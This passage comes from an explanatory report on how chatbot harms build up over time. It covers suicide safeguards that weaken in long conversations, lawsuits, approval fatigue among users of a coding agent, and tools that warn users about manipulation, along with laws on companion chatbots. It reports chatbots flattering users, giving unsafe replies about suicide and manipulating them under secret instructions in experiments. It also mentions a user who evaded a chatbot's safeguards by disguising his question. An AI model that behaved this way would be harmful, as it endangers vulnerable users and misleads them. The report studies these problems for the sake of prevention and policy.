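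Medical records avoid some of these problems because patients do not have to join a support group or answer an advertisement to be included. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. But these patients were already receiving psychiatric care, which makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot use or the illness came first.

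### Long conversations about suicide

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. The admission is credible because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem. However, OpenAI did not say how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards become less reliable.

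Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, call the same problem a known challenge across the industry and say that Anthropic has also reported it. They wrote this primer for a March 2026 workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's offices for AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The primer draws on company policies, clinical research and conversations with experts, and contains no new measurements of how chatbots behave.

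Its account of weakening safeguards includes users who deliberately get around a chatbot's rules. For example, the writer Django Ellenhorn has described getting past a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by disguising the purpose of his question. This is a serious failure, but it isn't normalisation, because he set out to get past the rules. Developers need to test for both deliberate evasion and normalisation, because a model that resists trickery may still become less safe over weeks of sincere conversation.

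Saltz and Leibowicz also explain why drift would be especially dangerous for suicidal users. A person's risk can rise and fall within a single conversation. A skilled therapist acknowledges the person's pain but also gently challenges distorted thoughts, such as the belief that they are a burden to everyone. A chatbot that only acknowledges the pain may leave such a belief unchallenged over many conversations. The primer adds that a chatbot with memory can carry delusions from one conversation to the next, yet fail to recognise that the person's risk is rising.

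#### The lawsuits

Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives. They allege gradual changes of the kind that tests of single answers miss.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish whether Character.AI's chatbot caused his death.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then came to confide in it, and that over several months it encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give dangerous answers in between. The number of recommendations doesn't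 show whether its other replies got worse.

Moore and colleagues report that seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. According to Stuff (2026), Reuters reported in March 2026 on a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini had driven a man to suicide.

Lawyers choose the excerpts that best support their client, so complaints and companies' legal responses are both poor samples of a conversation. If a case goes to trial, experts may be able to examine the complete logs and see how the chatbot's replies changed over time. Even complete logs from a few cases involving deaths could not show how common the problem is.

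#### Press reports and reviews

News coverage is an even worse guide to how common these harms are, because milder cases, such as a student who sleeps badly for a month because of a chatbot and then recovers, are unlikely to make the news. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. Suicide accounted for more than half of the cases with a clear description of severity, and reports about minors were more likely to involve a death, according to Stuff. The reviewers warn that such figures reflect what gets reported, and that media reports can't establish cause.

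Headlines can also make old evidence look new. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026), published in Futurism in October 2026, reported on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment and suicidal acts. The headline said that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". But the paper, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, drew on existing research and also described possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. Combining studies that show only a correlation doesn't establish that chatbot use causes these harms.

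Reviews may also count how often researchers discuss a harm rather than how often it happens. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found nine articles that recognised the risk of harmful replies. That count shows that researchers take the risk seriously, but not how many users have received such replies.

### Letting a coding agent act without approval

Coding agents provide the best data on whether people check AI less carefully over time, because the software can record each approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users had to approve each action by default but could choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%, Blockchain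 News reports.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. According to a summary on CFA UK's community site, experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. If so, they may have changed how they supervise Claude without becoming less careful.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of care than they seem, though. Someone who approves each step can stop Claude by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude may also do more in each turn when it doesn't have to wait for approval. If new users' turns averaged 5 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 10, the two groups would interrupt at almost the same rate, once every 100 actions for new users and once every 111 for experienced users.

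The rise in automatic approval has other explanations too. Anthropic notes that some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been less worried about the risks from the start, and users who had very bad experiences with Claude may have left.

#### Do people notice a dangerous command?

More worryingly, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude's permission requests. This might only mean that nearly all the commands were safe. Users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they were clearly willing to disagree with it.

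Anthropic tested whether people read approval requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

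This is good evidence that approving a long series of requests makes people worse at spotting a dangerous one, at least within a session. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of use. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check to replace these requests.

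Fatigue could explain the decline without any change in standards. A tired tester might approve a command without reading it and still believe she should read every one. Normalisation would mean she no longer saw anything wrong with approving commands unread.

Changes to settings look more like normalisation, because they turn an exception into a routine. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says that most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and that the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A user who clicks "approve" without reading can still change their mind at the next request, but after writing a broad rule they may not see another request.

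#### When is less checking reasonable?

Suppose reading a command properly takes ten seconds, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A user who read them all would spend nearly 28 hours reading for each dangerous command. That is a waste of time if the worst outcome is losing a scratch file, but probably worth it if Claude could delete a company's customer records.

Anthropic's figures show that many people relaxed their checks, but not whether they did so because they had learned which commands are safe. The reason matters here, as it did with the charity worker's reports.

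These results may also not apply to chatbots' written answers. A chatbot doesn't ask permission before giving medical advice, so nobody has an equivalent record of how carefully users check the advice.

### Which standards have slipped?

The evidence for normalisation is strongest in the chatbots' own replies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken, and both SIM-VAIL, the test with simulated vulnerable users, and Anthropic's tests of longer conversations found failures that early replies did not reveal. The evidence from real conversations is only suggestive. Claude's worst conversations about doubtful beliefs tended to escalate, and in the 19 logs, longer conversations were associated with claims of affection and sentience. But a user whose illness is getting worse will also send messages that are harder to answer well. Researchers could separate this effect from a weakening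 of the chatbot's safeguards by taking real conversations, with the users' consent, and inserting the same message about suicide after 5 turns and after 500. If the model answers the later one worse, the length or content of the conversation must be responsible.

Researchers have shown that some people ask chatbots for moral verdicts and act on them, and that a few regret it. The users who became more aggressive towards neighbours and relatives may have come to accept behaviour they would once have rejected. Or they may already have been angry and looking for support, which they would have found elsewhere. To tell which, researchers would have to randomly assign people to discuss their conflicts with a chatbot or not, then compare how each group's judgements of the same acts changed over several months.

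Experienced users of one coding agent approve more of its actions automatically, and people who have to approve a long series of commands miss most of the dangerous ones. Whether their standards have slipped depends on what they have stopped checking. Companies could find out by occasionally showing consenting users a harmless imitation of a dangerous command in their own work over several months. Users who ignore routine commands but still catch the imitation have learned which commands to check, while those who used to catch it and now approve it have become less careful about dangerous commands.

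## What reduces these harms, and at what cost?

Making chatbots flatter people less and act less like a friend is probably the most dependable way to reduce these harms, because it works even when users don't notice a problem. The main obstacle is that users like both behaviours. In experiments, warnings shown during a conversation have also made people less open to manipulation, but only within one sitting. Current laws rely mostly on reminders and crisis referrals, which do little about harm that builds up over months.

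### Changing the model

Several experiments described earlier show roughly what changing the model would achieve. In the three-week sycophancy trial, people who used a neutral chatbot were slightly more satisfied with their social lives than those who used a flattering one. In the UK trial, people who used versions that were less relationship-seeking were less sad to lose them, and their mental health was no worse. These average effects are small, but a developer can make such changes for every user at once without monitoring anyone's conversations.

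A company that acts alone may lose customers, because people tend to choose the flattering model. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 users of a flattering chatbot become dependent on it, and that a franker version would halve the rate. If 300 of the 1,000 leave for a rival that still flatters them, the number who become dependent is:

700 × 0.005 + 300 × 0.010 = 6.5

The change still prevents about a third of the cases, but it may prevent almost none if the people most prone to dependency are the ones who leave. A rule for all companies would avoid this problem, though regulators would have to define excessive flattery, and the experts who reviewed ImpactBench's verdicts often disagreed on questions like this.

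A more serious objection is that isolated people could lose support they value. A housebound man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may badly miss its warmth, and we can learn little about him from an average across the British population. Coldness can also hurt people, and some participants in the UK trial felt more negative about the coldest chatbot after saying goodbye to it.

This is a better argument for keeping warmth than flattery. A chatbot can be kind to the man and still suggest that his sister didn't mean to insult him. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone didn't significantly affect how much replies changed people's judgement, so developers could first reduce unwarranted agreement without changing the tone. They would need to check the result, because Kirk and colleagues found that making a model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic.

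The equivalent change for practical dependency is to give hints instead of answers, which largely prevented the loss of learning in the high-school mathematics experiment. ChatGPT's Study Mode works this way, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). But students have to choose to use it, and they have little reason to when a deadline is close.

### Carrying warning signs forward

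Filters that check one turn at a time miss risks that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes meant to help. The company trained ChatGPT to take more account of warning signs from earlier in the same conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, which carry such signs from one conversation to another.

Suppose a man writes on Monday that he wants to hurt his former business partner. On Thursday, in a new conversation, he asks when a certain office building closes. The second question looks harmless unless ChatGPT knows about the first remark. Safety summaries work in three steps:

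1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the earlier remark.
2. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT takes the note into account when it replies. It may try to calm the man down, withhold details or suggest something safer.

Mental-health specialists advised on when to write a note, how much of the past to include and how long to take it into account. OpenAI says the notes are separate from the memory it uses to personalise replies.

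The table shows how much safe responses improved in the company's tests.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These percentages show how much more often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations that OpenAI designed to imitate high-risk situations. They are not shares of real users or conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the figures are relative increases or percentage points. A relative increase of 50% could be a rise from 60% to 90%, leaving one response in ten unsafe, or from 20% to 30%, leaving seven in ten unsafe.

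The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them, so the notes seem to have little downside for most people. The downside could be greater for someone whose notes are inaccurate. For example, a novelist who asked about poisons for a plot might find ChatGPT evasive a week later and not know why.

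Safety summaries address one part of normalisation, the tendency of a model's replies to become less safe over time, and they cover only self-harm and violence. A similar system could record that a woman has cancelled plans with friends five times since March, but it would have to keep notes on the ordinary lives of far more people for months. OpenAI's limits on the summaries protect users' privacy, but they also prevent the system from detecting such slow changes.

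#### Why rare harms produce false alarms

Suppose a company screens 1 million users for a serious problem that affects 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people. Its system detects 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

real cases flagged = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

false alarms = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

share of alarms that are real = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) = 12%

About seven in every eight people flagged would not have the problem, even though the system is right about 99% of users.

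Waiting for a second alarm a month later would reduce false alarms. If the errors in the two months were unrelated, 1,215 real cases and about 100 false ones would remain, so 92% of the people flagged twice would have the problem. But the company would now miss 285 of the 1,500 real cases and delay help for the others by a month. The errors would probably be related, too, since a crime writer, for example, is likely to set off the alarm for the same reason both times.

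How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds. Asking someone how they have been sleeping does little harm if they are fine. Contacting their family can do a lot of harm, so it needs much stronger evidence.

### Feedback and break reminders

Telling people when a chatbot has been wrong can reduce unwarranted trust, as the experiments with good and bad advisers showed, though this works best for factual questions.

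There is little evidence that break reminders reduce dependency. A reminder after three hours would miss people who use a chatbot often but briefly, and even the group that used ChatGPT longest in the 28-day trial averaged only about six minutes a day.

Some reminders also tell users that they are talking to a machine. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that this interrupts the process of becoming attached. It might help someone who has started to forget this. But most users already know, and Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI system did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement. A lonely person might just find the reminder unpleasant.

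Adults may reasonably object to an app that decides when they have talked enough. Letting them set their own limits would meet much of this objection. A man who has repeatedly failed to cut down could set the app in the afternoon to lock from midnight until seven, when he knows he will find it hard to stop. Self-set limits would not help people who see no problem with their use.

### Warnings about manipulation

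In two recent experiments, live warnings about manipulative replies reduced the chatbot's influence, but neither experiment shows that a warning system would work well in everyday use.

#### AI Watchdog

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. The dog names the suspected tactic and asks the user to think again, without changing the chatbot's reply.

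The researchers randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation about social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were meant to be manipulative. In these, it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, raised a topic the user hadn't asked about or encouraged something harmful. For example, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than one nearby. Participants then chose whether to follow its suggestion, and could flag any reply they thought was manipulative.

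| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss significantly reduced how often people followed the suggestions. Half of the people with no intervention chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning.

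The warning that required a written reply didn't significantly reduce compliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected it to give the most protection, because stopping to think has helped people resist bad AI advice in other experiments. The two kinds of live warning didn't differ significantly, so the study can't show that having to write a reply made the warning worse. With only 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real benefit from the briefings.

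No intervention significantly increased flagging, and 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much manipulation they thought they had seen. The dismissable warning therefore changed people's choices without making them measurably better at recognising manipulation. It might have made them better at judging the chatbot's suggestions, or just more inclined to refuse its suggestions. The reported results don't show which, because they cover only the choices that followed manipulative replies.

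The warning tool also warned too often, giving about four warnings on the 18 replies that were not meant to be manipulative. Human reviewers found manipulation in only about 2% of a sample of such replies, so most of these warnings were probably false alarms. If the tool warned as often in everyday use, someone using an honest chatbot would get a warning about once every five replies. They would probably learn to ignore the warnings, much as the testers who approved a long series of commands became worse at noticing a dangerous one.

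#### DISARM

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed warning on 488 Americans. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, and exchanged seven to ten messages with it. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

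About half of the participants, chosen at random, used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, these participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the display. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic behind it and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary kept count across the conversation.

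Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. On average, ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view without DISARM and 3.3 points with it (d = 0.50). DISARM users also rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

Other outcomes changed less or not at all. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups. DISARM lowered their intention to follow the chatbot's advice, but by less than it lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and motives. Even with the warnings on screen, about 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

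The biggest limitation is that DISARM showed users the tactics the chatbot had planned before writing each reply, whereas a real product would have to recognise manipulation from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried to do this automatically, their system agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so it isn't clear what a better system should learn to detect.

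The general notice might also account for much of the effect. In an experiment described earlier, simply telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive, even though it was correcting mistaken beliefs. A false warning could therefore put people off good advice. To find out whether DISARM does this, researchers would need to show it to people using an honest chatbot. They would also need to repeat the test over months, because both experiments measured the effects within one session.

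#### Who watches the conversation?

A system like this has to read everything the user and the chatbot write. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The system could also identify which users are easiest to influence, which would be valuable to advertisers. The researchers therefore want the software to run on the user's own device, although their prototype used a model on a remote server.

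They also point out that a warning can itself steer people. A hotel chain that owned the dog could make it bark only at recommendations for rival hotels. The warning changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, so they might not notice the bias. Independent auditors would need to check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

### Limits for minors

Companies can restrict children's use more easily than adults', partly because people accept more paternalism towards children. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was building a system to estimate whether each ChatGPT user was under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for minors, which restricts content such as romantic role-play. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can turn off ChatGPT's memory and set hours when it is unavailable. They may also receive an alert if the company's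 software and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm.

These measures could reduce emotional dependency, and turning off memory would keep notes from old conversations out of new ones. But there is little evidence on how much chatbot use is too much for a 15-year-old. A teenager who reaches a usage limit can also open another app.

Limits and alerts could do the most harm to children who have few other people to turn to. A parent who learns that their daughter is suicidal may save her life. But if she confided in the chatbot because her father hits her, an alert to him could put her in danger. A false alarm could also teach her not to tell anyone how she feels. Human review reduces these risks, but strangers may then read a child's most private messages.

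### Notice before a companion changes

Companies can also harm attached users by suddenly removing or altering a companion, as the grief over the closure of Soulmate suggests. They could announce the change several weeks ahead, let people save their conversations and, where possible, keep the old version available for a while. These steps cost little compared with running the service, but none of the studies discussed here tested whether they reduce distress. A long notice period might prolong distress for some people.

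A fixed notice period would be dangerous if the old version was doing harm. For example, OpenAI was right to withdraw its overly flattering GPT-4o update quickly. A sensible rule would allow urgent safety changes and require the company to explain them to users.

### What the law requires

California passed its first law on companion chatbots in 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but its definition is broad enough that it could include some general-purpose assistants. As enacted, it required operators to:

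- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was
- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This is a poor measurement over time because the total could rise if more users are in distress, if the software gets better at detecting distress or if the product gains users. The total also counts referrals instead of people. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine alone could have added more than 100 referrals, and the total would not have shown that one boy was getting worse. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal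 thoughts, but it does not specify any, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), on 10 September 2026. Known as Adam's Law after Raine, it amended the section of SB 243 that contained these duties and added new rules for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans. Operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the law.

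Protecting children in this way also affects adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Adults may therefore have to give up some privacy or accept a service designed for children. An earlier California bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), would have gone further by keeping children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly out of concern that it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

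New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours as it continues. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law themselves. California's SB 243 does allow people harmed by a violation to sue.

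In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that address dependency more directly. The draft, which covers AI services that imitate human personality, would require providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependency, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Assessing dependency comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but it also intrudes most on privacy, because a company can't judge someone's dependency without analysing how they talk and behave. It also has the same problem with false alarms.

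The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has investigated companies' chatbot policies, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots. The answers could reveal what the companies already know, but the orders don't set a standard for companies to meet.

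| Law or action | Harms it mainly addresses | Measurement over time |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Emotional dependency in minors; unsafe replies about suicide | Yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Emotional dependency and unsafe replies, in minors | Limits require operators to track the time minors spend |
| New York's companion law | Emotional dependency; unsafe replies about suicide | None |
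| China's 2025 draft | Emotional dependency | Assessment of users' dependence |
| FTC orders | Harms to children, including dependency | Asks what companies already measure |

The rules on suicide may prevent some of the worst results of normalisation, but they don't require anyone to check whether a chatbot's replies become less safe over a long conversation. Telling users that a chatbot is not human might correct a mistaken belief, but it doesn't show them how accurate the chatbot's advice is. Neither SB 243 as enacted nor New York's law prohibits the emotional appeals that companion apps use when people try to leave. These measures barely address practical dependency.

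Lawmakers could require better measurement without having companies read everyone's messages. For example, a large company could survey random samples of consenting users before and after it releases a new model, asking about loneliness, time with other people and failed attempts to use the chatbot less. About 1,570 people in each sample would be enough to detect an average change of 0.1 standard deviations, by the formula given earlier. A survey of that size would still miss very rare harms, and people in the worst trouble might not answer it.
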